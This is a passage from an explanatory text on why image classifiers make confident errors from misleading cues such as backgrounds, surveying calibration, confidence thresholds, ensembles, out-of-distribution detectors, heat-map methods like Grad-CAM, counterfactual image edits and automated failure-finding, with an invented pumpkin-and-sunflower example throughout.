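| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 475 (95%) | 0 points | 0 points |

The total of 1.4 percentage points is a good result, and the top bin appears perfect. But suppose 20 of its 500 pictures show pumpkins in fields, and the classifier labels only 4 of them correctly. Of the other 480, it labels 471 correctly, or about 98 per cent. If the average confidence is 95 per cent in both groups, it is about 3 points too low for the 480 and 75 points too high for the 20, and the errors cancel exactly across the bin.

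A better temperature can't fix this, because the same temperature applies to every picture. A value high enough for the pumpkins in fields would make the classifier's confidence far too low on the rest. The calibration error would also hardly change if the classifier got all 20 pumpkins wrong. Someone who wants to know whether to trust its confidence on pumpkins in fields has to collect such pictures and measure calibration on them separately.

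### Overconfident networks and later results

Guo and colleagues made calibration a common concern in 2017, when they found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. On most of the datasets they tested, the calibration error was between 4 and 10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which includes sunflowers but not pumpkins, it was 16.5 per cent for a 110-layer ResNet, compared with 4.9 per cent for LeNet, a less accurate five-layer network from the 1990s.

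Networks tended to be worse calibrated if they were deeper, wider or trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and so limits the gaps between logits. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these changes caused the overconfidence, but they found that it could easily be reduced by choosing one temperature on pictures set aside from training. This lowered the calibration error of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 to 1.3 per cent, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent.

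Four years later, newer designs no longer fitted the same pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one ResNet, the calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8 per cent whether its initial training used 1.3 million pictures or 300 million.

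Comparisons of calibration between models depend partly on how researchers measure calibration error. Within one family of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used to group pictures by confidence. With many bins, each contains few pictures, and chance differences between accuracy and confidence inflate the measured error.

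*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent models are often underconfident rather than overconfident. It finds that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, has larger calibration errors than vision transformers on familiar kinds of picture, but that temperature scaling corrects most of them. So a recent classifier that confidently labels a pumpkin a sunflower isn't necessarily overconfident in general. The pumpkin could be one of a few exceptions, with the classifier's confidence usually too low.

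### Calibration on unfamiliar pictures

All these corrections use pictures similar to the training pictures, so a temperature chosen on sunflowers in fields may be wrong for photographs from a pumpkin farm. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier research found calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even where accuracy partly holds up. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration got worse as they added blur, noise and other damage to ImageNet pictures, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for older designs. Larger models also kept their calibration better.

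Damaged pictures are an artificial kind of shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural shifts, such as wildlife cameras in new places and mammograms from different scanners, by training 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from the weights of a large pretrained model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied.

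They also found a simple way to improve temperature scaling under shift, which was to add photographs of unrelated textures when choosing the temperature, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration pictures. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks for models trained from scratch, including the medical ones, where the textures looked nothing like the scans. But it often made calibration worse on familiar pictures. A likely reason is that the textures raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on all pictures, even though accuracy has fallen only on the shifted ones.

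None of the eight tasks was designed to put objects on misleading backgrounds, so these results don't show how well calibrated the models would be on pumpkins in fields. They do show that a correction can improve average calibration across a set of unfamiliar pictures, but the average can still hide a small group of confident errors, as in the invented example.

### Refusing to answer below a threshold

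The simplest safeguard is to set a minimum confidence and leave any picture below it unlabelled, perhaps passing it to a person. The pumpkin labelled "sunflower" at 94.7 per cent would still pass a threshold of 90 per cent. A temperature of 2 would bring its confidence below the threshold, but would do the same to many correct labels. Changing the temperature can alter which of two pictures has the higher confidence only when there are more than two labels, and even then temperature scaling is not designed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

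A confidence threshold works well on familiar pictures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared softmax confidence with many other scores for detecting errors. They measured the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over all possible thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network mislabelled about 5.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures, but the average error rate among those accepted was 0.6 per cent. When the researchers added blur, noise and other damage, this average rose to 9.3 per cent.

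The increase was larger when the objects were less familiar. In a test built from ImageNet, the training and test pictures belonged to the same 13 broad classes but showed different kinds of object within them. For a convolutional network, the average error among accepted pictures rose from 0.8 per cent on familiar kinds to 17.5 per cent on new ones. For a vision transformer, it rose from 0.2 to 10.5 per cent.

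Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from the literature, and none beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. They also found that rounding can make a confidence threshold less effective. When the gap between logits is very large, a computer using 32-bit numbers may round the confidence to exactly 1, so right and wrong answers tie. With 64-bit numbers, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 gave a correct label higher confidence than a wrong one 95 per cent of the time, up from 86 per cent with 32-bit numbers.

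A misleading background makes a threshold less useful because it raises the confidence of the wrong label. Suppose the field supplied 3 of the 8 points in the logit for "sunflower" and nothing to the other labels. A picture of the same pumpkin on a kitchen table would then produce logits of 5, 5 and 3, and the classifier's confidence would be only 46.8 per cent. The threshold would reject the kitchen picture and accept the field picture, in which the background had caused the error.

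Raising the confidence threshold removes some wrong labels but also rejects more correct ones. *A³Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two ordinary photographs of dogs. A network labelled one "dog" with 98 per cent confidence and the other "cat" with 97 per cent, so a threshold high enough to reject the wrong label is almost high enough to reject the correct one.

Better calibration may matter less here than higher accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from one family. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had a calibration error 0.9 points lower. They assigned a penalty to each wrong label and a smaller one to each abstention. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless it abstained on more than 70 per cent of pictures.

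### Agreement among several networks

Another check is to train several networks separately, called an ensemble, and either average their softmax values or accept a label only if the networks agree. If three networks give "sunflower" 95, 60 and 25 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, and the disagreement is a reason to look at the photograph. This works for errors caused by chance differences in training, because another network is unlikely to repeat them.

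Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three models drawn at random from those they had trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction the researchers used. Choosing a temperature for each model before averaging worked better under shift than choosing one for the ensemble afterwards. The texture photographs that helped single models often made ensembles worse.

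Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead run one network many times with random parts switched off. Jaeger and colleagues averaged 50 such runs. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, this cut a convolutional network's average error among accepted pictures from 9.3 to 8.1 per cent. But on microscope pictures of tissue that differed from the training pictures, it raised a vision transformer's error from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent. Repeated runs of one network are therefore a poor substitute for separate networks in at least some cases.

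Separate networks usually learn from the same pictures, so they may all have learned to associate fields with sunflowers. DenseNet-121's low score on ImageNet-A shows that networks of different designs can share weaknesses. An ensemble is more likely to expose the error if its members learned from collections in which pumpkins and sunflowers had different backgrounds.

Wei and colleagues instead compare a photograph's label with the labels of altered copies, which they make by shifting the photograph or changing it in other ways used during training. If most copies get a different label, the original moves up a list of pictures for people to check. At the top of the list, the share of errors that had passed a confidence threshold was on average 164 per cent higher than with five earlier methods. For the pumpkin, a copy without the field would be more informative than a shifted one, which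 would still contain most of the field and would probably also be labelled "sunflower".

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A third safeguard is a detector that screens out pictures unlike those in training, so that they get no label. It gives each picture a familiarity score. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

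The score can be the softmax confidence, but other scores keep information that the softmax discards. One is the energy score, which is the logarithm of exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ). Logits of 8, 5 and 3 give the same softmax values as logits of −2, −5 and −7, but the energy score is 8.1 for the first set and −1.9 for the second. Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far a picture's features are from the average features of each class, or from those of the most similar training pictures.

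Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which 70 per cent of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background. They then tested methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures on landscapes that had familiar backgrounds but no birds, and on unrelated pictures such as house numbers and rooms. With the energy score, 74 per cent of the landscapes passed as familiar, compared with 37 per cent of the unrelated pictures. With distance from the class averages, the figures were 69 and 0.8 per cent. A detector can therefore reject nearly all unrelated pictures and still accept most pictures with backgrounds like those in training.

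The networks labelled 94 per cent of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81 per cent of the land scenes "landbird", so the background usually decided the label. But the learned link between bird and background is only part of the problem. When Ming and colleagues made each background equally common for both kinds of bird, 60 per cent of the landscapes still passed. A lake looks much like a training picture of a bird on a lake, even when the water is no clue to the kind of bird. The results varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the difference between 60 and 74 per cent is uncertain.

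Zohrabi and colleagues tested 12 detectors, including their own method, SPROD, on five collections of this kind. SPROD calculates the average features of each class and uses these averages to label the training pictures. Within each class, it separates the pictures it labelled correctly from those it confused with another class, and calculates an average for each group. It moves pictures to the nearest group in their class, recalculates the averages, and scores a new picture by its distance from the nearest one. Sunflowers indoors can then have their own average instead of being included in one dominated by sunflowers in fields.

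The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed as familiar, so lower is better.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Softmax confidence | Distance to similar training pictures | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| City and country scenes without cars | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Bald men, for a network that labels hair colour | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
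| Two animals missing from the label list, in familiar settings | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Misleading ImageNet cues alone, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

The distance scores do far better on scenes without birds in the tests by Zohrabi and colleagues than in the experiment by Ming and colleagues. This is probably because Zohrabi and colleagues mostly used pretrained networks without training them further on each collection. When they did train the networks further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse. Training to separate two kinds of bird may weaken the features that indicate whether a bird is present.

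The pictures of animals that the classifier has no label for are the closest match to a pumpkin in a field when "pumpkin" isn't a label, because they show these animals in settings common in its training pictures. Even with SPROD, a method for detecting unlabelled kinds of object, about 70 per cent of these pictures went undetected, and the figure varied widely between repeated runs.

If "pumpkin" is one of the labels the classifier can choose, detecting unfamiliar pictures is the wrong way to find the mistake. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers often test such detectors on whether a picture comes from outside the training collection, when the stated aim is to find wrong labels. They tested a vision transformer on house numbers that included digits missing from training. The average error among accepted pictures was 14.7 per cent with softmax confidence and 12.4 per cent with a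 distance score. On new kinds of object within the 13 ImageNet classes, the distance score did worse, with an error of 15.9 per cent compared with 10.5 per cent for softmax confidence. The training pictures include both pumpkins and fields, so a photograph of a pumpkin in a field may be new only in combining them. A detector could therefore correctly accept it as familiar even though the classifier had labelled it "sunflower".

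## How to test which cue caused a mistake

A confidence threshold or a detector can only help decide whether to accept the label "sunflower". Finding out why the classifier chose that label takes experiments on the photograph. The cheapest ones come first, because they can make the others unnecessary:

1. Check the correct label, the label list and the other objects in the picture.
2. Hide parts of the picture to find out which ones affect the scores.
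3. Change one cue at a time, such as the background or the colour, and keep everything else the same.
4. Repeat the edits that made a difference on many other pictures.

If the list of possible labels lacks "pumpkin", no edit to the photograph can produce the right label, and tests can only help explain why "sunflower" beat the other wrong ones. If real sunflowers grow along the edge of the field, covering them and running the classifier again shows whether they were responsible. Another check is to look at the training pictures labelled "sunflower" whose features are closest to those of the photograph. Several pumpkins among them would suggest labelling errors, while several distant fields would suggest that the classifier relied on the background.

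There is some evidence that seeing similar training pictures helps people judge a label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether a classifier's labels were right. Some pictures were correctly labelled, some were mislabelled and some had been deliberately altered. On ImageNet, people who saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence were right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for those who also saw the three closest training pictures with that label. For dog breeds, the extra pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent, perhaps because most people can't tell similar breeds apart.

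### The same pumpkin on plain grey

If the list includes "pumpkin" and the field contains no sunflowers, the most useful measurement is the sunflower logit minus the pumpkin logit (the "score"). A positive score means the model ranks "sunflower" above "pumpkin". Confidence is less useful because it also depends on every other label and barely changes near the top of its range. With two labels, raising the score from 6 to 8 raises confidence only from 99.8 to 99.97 per cent.

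Here are invented scores for three versions of the photograph.

| Picture | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin in the field | +3 | 20:1 for sunflower |
| Same pumpkin on plain grey | −2 | 7:1 for pumpkin |
| Same field with the pumpkin removed | +2.5 | 12:1 for sunflower |

Replacing the field with grey lowers the score by 5 points and reverses the label. The empty field scores nearly as high as the original photograph. So in this picture, the field was necessary for the error and almost enough to produce it.

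Adding the pumpkin to the empty field, however, raises the score from +2.5 to +3, so in the field the pumpkin shifts the score slightly towards the wrong label. Scoring a fourth picture, of plain grey with nothing on it, helps to explain this. If the blank picture scores 0, the pumpkin lowers the score by 2 points on grey but raises it by half a point in the field, so its effect depends on its surroundings. If the blank picture scores −2.5, the pumpkin adds half a point in both places. The correct label on grey would then come from the grey itself, and would not be evidence that the classifier recognises pumpkins.

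Now suppose the pumpkin scores +3 in the field and +2 on grey. The background accounts for only 1 point and the label stays wrong without it, so colour or texture is a more likely cause. The next edit is to recolour the pumpkin on grey from orange to green or white, leaving its outline, shading and ribs unchanged. If the score drops to −1, the colour was necessary for the error on grey. If it stays near +2, the next step is to restore the orange and smooth out the ribs. If neither edit changes the score much, it is worth making both at once, since either cue may be enough by itself to cause the error.

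### When an edit changes more than intended

Moving the pumpkin to a grey background also gives it a cut edge and removes its shadow. Cutting the pumpkin out and pasting it back into the same place in the same field measures the effect of the editing alone. The score should stay near +3. If it falls to +1, the editing lowers the score by 2 points, and the switch from field to grey accounts for only the remaining 3. Pasting the pumpkin into a different field is another useful control, because it keeps the kind of scenery but changes the picture. Xiao and colleagues did much the same with backgrounds from the same class.

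Plain grey is itself an unusual background, so the result should also hold on black, white and a kitchen table. For the picture without the pumpkin, filling the hole in two different ways helps in case one leaves a trace of orange or adds a flower.

The pumpkin should stay the same size and in the same place when the background changes. Moving it around the grey picture and shrinking it, with no other changes, tests whether position and size matter. Cropping is a poor test of the background because it both removes scenery and enlarges the pumpkin.

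Programs that edit pictures automatically can add new cues. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a program that changes faces from young to old. It put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age go together in pictures of men. If a classifier's label changed after that edit, the patches might be the reason. A program asked to turn a pumpkin green might likewise add leaves.

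Some edits, such as adding a faint pattern that looks like random noise, can change the label without revealing any cue that a person could name. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (April 2026) therefore recommends visible edits that ideally change only one concept.

### Hiding regions and reading single patches

If no particular cue is suspected yet, hiding one region at a time can narrow the search. A computer covers a small square of the picture, records the label's score, then moves the square along and repeats this over the whole picture. The label depends most on the regions that lower the score most when covered. Another method cuts the picture into patches and runs the classifier on each one separately. A common version averages the scores of all the patches that contain a given pixel.

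The two methods can disagree because hiding a region tests whether the label depends on it when the rest of the picture is visible, whereas testing it as a separate patch shows whether the region is enough on its own. Suppose one of the classifier's features is fully active whenever rows of leaves appear anywhere. If only one half of the field is hidden, rows are still visible in the other half, so the score doesn't change. Hiding both halves might lower it by 5 points. Someone who covered only one small square at a time would wrongly conclude that the field didn't matter.

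Classifying patches separately would immediately reveal the leaves as a cue, but it can also exaggerate a cue's influence. A patch of leaves may be labelled "sunflower" on its own even if the pumpkin affects the label much more in the whole picture. An enlarged patch is also unlike anything in the training data. The same problem applies to the small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident label on CIFAR-10.

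Researchers can read a label from each patch in a vision transformer without cutting up the picture, as Bersch and colleagues did to identify their found-but-lost errors. Because the picture stays whole, though, a patch's label may reflect other parts of it.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

"Heat map" is another name for a saliency map, like the one that revealed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. One of the best-known methods for making one is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each feature still has a separate strength at every position in a coarse grid. The calculation has three steps:

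1. For every feature and position, work out how much the logit would rise if the feature became slightly stronger there.
2. Average these numbers over all positions to get one weight for each feature.
3. At each position, multiply the strength of every feature by its weight, add the products, and replace any negative total with zero.

If y is the logit, Aₖ(i, j) the strength of feature k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions, the formulas are

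αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions

map(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

Suppose there are only two features, leafy rows with a weight of 0.5 for "sunflower" and round ribbed shapes with a weight of −0.3. In part of the field their strengths are 4 and 0, which gives 2 − 0 = 2. On the pumpkin they are 1 and 5, which gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the last step changes this to zero. The map is bright over that part of the field and blank over the pumpkin.

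The pumpkin area is blank because it counted against "sunflower". Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because such areas probably belong to other labels. A second map for "pumpkin" would help show whether the area supported that label. You can also replace the logit with any other differentiable quantity, such as the sunflower logit minus the pumpkin logit.

Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network and part of a backward calculation, so it typically takes about a tenth of the computation needed for hiding regions. In an example with a cat and a dog, the two methods produced very similar maps. But Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, only 14 by 14 squares for two common older networks, so it can't separate a petal from the leaf next to it.

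### What heat maps leave out

Even an accurate map shows only where the important features are. If it is bright over the pumpkin, the cause of the mistake could be the orange skin, the ribs or the round outline, since all three are in the same place.

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* describes a network that labelled faces as smiling or not smiling. Four kinds of heat map were brightest mainly around the mouth, as most people would expect. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues then edited the faces by hand. In some pictures, closing an open mouth barely lowered the network's confidence. Darker skin pushed the label towards "not smiling" and more make-up pushed it towards "smiling", even when the mouth stayed almost the same. The evidence comes from a handful of faces, and the researchers could not always separate skin colour from lighting, but the heat maps did not show that either might matter.

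Two of those four methods have a more basic problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and made new maps along the way. By the end none of the learned weights were left, so a map of what drove the network's output should have looked completely different.

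Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. Guided Backprop traces the logit back to the pixels but discards negative values at every layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Both were among the methods that had highlighted the mouth in the smile experiment. Their maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

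Two other methods multiply each pixel by a measure of its effect, so the outline of the bird remained visible even after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the values were scrambled, which a person looking at the picture could easily miss.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network hadn't learned to recognise digits. A method that fails these tests can't show whether a network learned to use the field. Passing them is necessary but doesn't prove that the map is right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adds that the maps change by different amounts in different networks, so each combination of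 network and method needs its own test.

### Can heat maps find a cue nobody suspects?

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal misleading cues only on networks whose cues they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such networks for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. They used photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees.

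They confirmed that the networks used these cues by measuring a "spurious score". This is the share of pictures that switch to the label in question when the cue is added, out of pictures that had neither the cue nor that label before. A network counted as misled if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all the cues were below 0.1. The equivalent test for the sunflower classifier would be to put 100 other objects in a field. If it then labelled 30 of them "sunflower", the score would be 0.3.

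Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the user knew what to look for and had pictures containing the cue. They worked less well for the blur. With ordinary pictures and an unknown cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished networks that relied on the cue from normal ones. Heat maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a tag even when the network did not use it. A bright patch over the field is therefore a reason to edit the field, but not enough evidence that the field caused the label.

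Adebayo and colleagues then showed three kinds of explanation to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. When they had not been warned about possible misleading cues, none of the explanations helped them detect the problem. Even with a warning, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method measures how strongly a label depends on a concept the user chooses in advance. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

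In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some participants saw maps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture and has no connection with the classifier. They judged 72.1 per cent of the ImageNet labels correctly, compared with 72.6 per cent for people who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4 per cent for those who saw no map. When the researchers left out the disturbed pictures and weighted the rest by how common they are, maps helped by a few points. The unconnected program also helped, so some of that benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

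### Testing for a habit

The three edited pictures of the pumpkin all come from one photograph. Finding out whether the classifier often makes this mistake requires repeating the edits on other pumpkins in other fields, and on sunflowers in kitchens. Suppose that replacing the field with a grey background in photographs of 40 pumpkins changes 18 labels from "sunflower" to "pumpkin" and one from "pumpkin" to "sunflower". If the background made no difference, changes in the two directions would be about equally common, so this result would suggest that the fields contribute to the mistake.

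Researchers should confirm a cue on new pictures, not just the ones that suggested it. If they test 100 possible cues, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, they can expect about five false alarms even if the classifier uses none of those cues. Repeating the test on new pictures will remove most of them. But researchers can only test a cue, such as the field, once someone has thought of it, and with 1,000 labels nobody can guess every cue in advance.

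### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues strong enough to produce a label even when the object is absent. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise in the second step below.

1. For each class, the computer recorded how much every feature contributed to the class's logit on the training pictures. It then looked for groups of contributions that rose and fell together, such as those that were high whenever a bird feeder was present.
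2. For each of the 128 groups that varied most, it started from a plain grey picture and altered it to make the group's contribution as large as possible. It kept the ten groups whose new pictures got the class label with the highest confidence.
3. A person looked at each new picture, the five training pictures in which the group was strongest, and their Grad-CAM maps. The person marked the cue as harmful if all of them pointed to something other than the object.

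Checking a class took about 45 seconds, and checking all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 cues in 233 classes remained. One cue for "hummingbird" was a feeder. About 15 per cent of that class's training pictures showed a feeder, and another 15 per cent showed part of one. Graffiti produced the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves produced "koala".

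Requiring three kinds of evidence should reduce false alarms. An earlier search by other researchers used looser criteria and found 630 cues in 357 classes. It also used a different network and looked at single features, so the larger number doesn't directly measure how many mistakes that search made.

The strongest check used real photographs that showed the cue without the object. This avoids a weakness of masks, which can leave the object's outline visible or cover much of the surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs and collected 75 for each of 100 cues. Two people confirmed that the object was missing, and at least two of four classifiers had to give its label anyway. Because the photographs were selected partly for being mislabelled, they show that a cue alone can be enough to produce the label, but not how often a feeder with no bird is labelled "hummingbird"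 in ordinary use.

The researchers could still use the collection to compare classifiers. For each cue, they calculated the chance that a classifier gives the object's label a higher probability on a real picture of the object than on a picture with only the cue. A classifier that ignored the cues should score 1. The ResNet-50 averaged 0.63. A large ConvNeXt averaged 0.80 when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.91 when first trained on a version with about 21,000 classes. Some cues, including bird feeders, have their own labels in the larger version, so learning a label for the cue seems to help, though it doesn't solve the whole problem.

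The researchers also left the picture unchanged and edited the network, removing any positive contribution from the harmful groups before calculating the logit. The ResNet-50's average rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. The ConvNeXt trained on 1,000 classes improved by less than 2 points. The same method could remove a group of features for fields in the sunflower classifier, without leaving cut edges or missing shadows in the picture.

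### Generating pictures to find failures

Photographs of an object in an unusual setting can be scarce, but a program that makes pictures from written descriptions can produce thousands. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used such a program to look for failures in a ResNet-50 classifier. They generated realistic pictures of a fly, ran the classifier on them and kept the ones it mislabelled. A captioning program then described those pictures, for instance as a fly in focus on a yellow flower against a green background.

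Next they generated new pictures from the caption and compared the error rate with that of the plain request. To find which part of the caption caused the errors, they tested each sentence separately and removed adjectives such as "yellow". For the flies, the words "it is on a flower" alone made the label "bee" about 500 times as common. The table lists each wrong label and the share of generated pictures that received it.

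| Object and wrong label | Added description | Plain request | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "bee" | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Robin, "hummingbird" | flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% |
| Sea anemone, "daisy" | yellow and white, blurred background | 0.32% | 1.33% |
| Jeep, "snowplow" | parked in the snow | 0.30% | 17.86% |

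The first two rows count an error only if the correct label was also missing from the top three, which is a stricter test than in the other rows. The large ratios come partly from very low starting rates, so the last column better shows how serious each failure is. More than a sixth of the jeeps in snow were labelled snowploughs, while fewer than one in a hundred flies on flowers were labelled bees.

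Generating pictures from descriptions is a weaker test than moving one pumpkin to a grey background, because each description produces an entirely new picture. If the description changes to put a jeep in snow, the jeep in the new picture may also have snow on its bonnet or face a different way. Averaging over many pictures evens out random differences, but not those that tend to come with snow, such as a snow-covered bonnet.

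A false alarm can also come from the program that makes the pictures. Wiles and colleagues found that it drew the wrong object for 1.45 per cent of clear requests, which is higher than several of the error rates in the table. If it sometimes draws a bee when asked for a fly on a flower, the label "bee" is correct for those pictures. They therefore repeated the test with another program, DALL·E 2. The classifier labelled none of its 30 plain flies "bee", but it gave that label to nine of 30 flies on flowers. With 30 real photographs of each kind from a web search, the number rose only from zero to two. In a formal test, the differences for flies and crayfish were too large to put down to chance, but the researchers did not run that test on the other cases.

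Real photographs confirmed few of the other failures. The researchers had found 36 more combinations of object and wrong label, including the last three rows of the table, and looked up about 100 photographs for each description. For 30 of the 36, no photograph received the wrong label, with or without the added description. They suggest there were too few photographs. That is plausible for errors that occur once in a hundred pictures, but less convincing for white, fluffy feather boas, because the network labelled 42 per cent of the generated ones "Maltese dog". Perhaps the search returned different kinds of picture, or the generated boas actually looked like dogs. The error did appear in real photographs of flying robins, about 10 per cent of which got the label "hummingbird", compared with 1 per cent for robins in general.

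### Describing failures in words

Later methods start from existing pictures and look for a sentence that describes the hard ones. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) divide a collection into easy and hard pictures, usually by the model's confidence, and group similar pictures within each part. They compare each hard group with the most similar easy one and choose sentences from a prepared list, such as "taken at night", that fit the hard pictures better. They measure the fit with a CLIP model.

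A sentence can describe a hard cluster correctly without explaining why it is hard. Csurka and colleagues therefore count a sentence as describing a real failure only if the model does worse than average, by a set margin, across all the pictures that the sentence fits. In one test on street scenes, their methods often picked out fog and rain, although neither had lowered performance enough to meet this standard. Several methods missed a real problem, night-time, because the easy clusters used for comparison also contained night pictures.

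Dividing pictures by confidence would fail in the pumpkin example, because a pumpkin labelled "sunflower" with 91 per cent confidence would count as easy and the method would not select a sentence about it. If the correct labels are available, the pictures can instead be divided by whether they were labelled correctly. The list of sentences must also include something like "in a field", since the method can only select from that list.

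*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, October 2025) describes SAIA, a system that does not need a prepared list of cues. A language model that can process pictures suggests a cue, writes short programs to edit or generate pictures with and without it, and revises its suggestion based on the scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, the system tests it by generating a new set of pictures of the object with the cue and another without it. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the search starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

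In one example, SAIA's first explanation was that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings such as classrooms. In the new pictures, bears scored highest when a child was playing with them, whatever the setting, so SAIA changed its explanation. It also found that a CLIP model recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in pictures, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

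To measure how often such conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each depend on a known cue. The cues are of 18 kinds, including colour, material and background. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the cue, such as a beach, and lowers the object's score when the cue is absent. SAIA's explanations improved over successive rounds and were better than those of versions without the final test. But each model has only one planted cue, which can be described in a short phrase. A real error may have several causes, and a system that looks for a single explanation could pass its own test after finding only one of them.

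## Whether models that combine images and language make the same mistakes

The CLIP model in SAIA's tests, which recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, is a vision-language model, meaning that it learns from images together with text. The two main kinds of vision-language model are matching models such as CLIP, which compare a picture with a set of phrases and return the closest one, and question-answering models such as GPT-5, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. Both usually learn from web pictures and their captions rather than from a fixed list of labels. But captions rarely identify which part of the picture each word describes, so a model can still treat a field as evidence for "sunflower".

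### How a matching model could call the pumpkin a sunflower

CLIP has two networks. One turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase such as "a photo of a pumpkin" into a list of the same length. The score for the phrase is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 minus the cosine distance that Bersch and colleagues used to compare labels. CLIP then multiplies every similarity by a fixed number and applies the softmax. Suppose the pumpkin photograph has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a sunflower", 0.25 with "a photo of a pumpkin" and 0.20 with "a photo of hay". With a multiplier of 100, the logits are 27, 25 and 20, and the confidence in "sunflower" is 88 per cent, although its similarity is only 0.02 higher than that of "pumpkin".

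The numbers for each phrase have the same function as the weights in an ordinary classifier's last layer. But here the user writes the list of labels, so if "pumpkin" is missing, the user can add it with one new phrase and no training.

During training, the computer raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers the picture's similarity to other captions. If most pictures with "sunflower" in the caption show a field, the computer can raise the right similarities by matching the features of fields to that word. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model with one feature for the object and one for the background. They proved that if the background nearly always goes with the caption and is prominent enough in the picture, the model makes many errors when the background is the wrong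 one.

They also trained CLIP models further on nine kinds of object, giving each kind its own background colour in most of the pictures. Training with CLIP's method made the models no more robust than ordinary training with labels did, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object.

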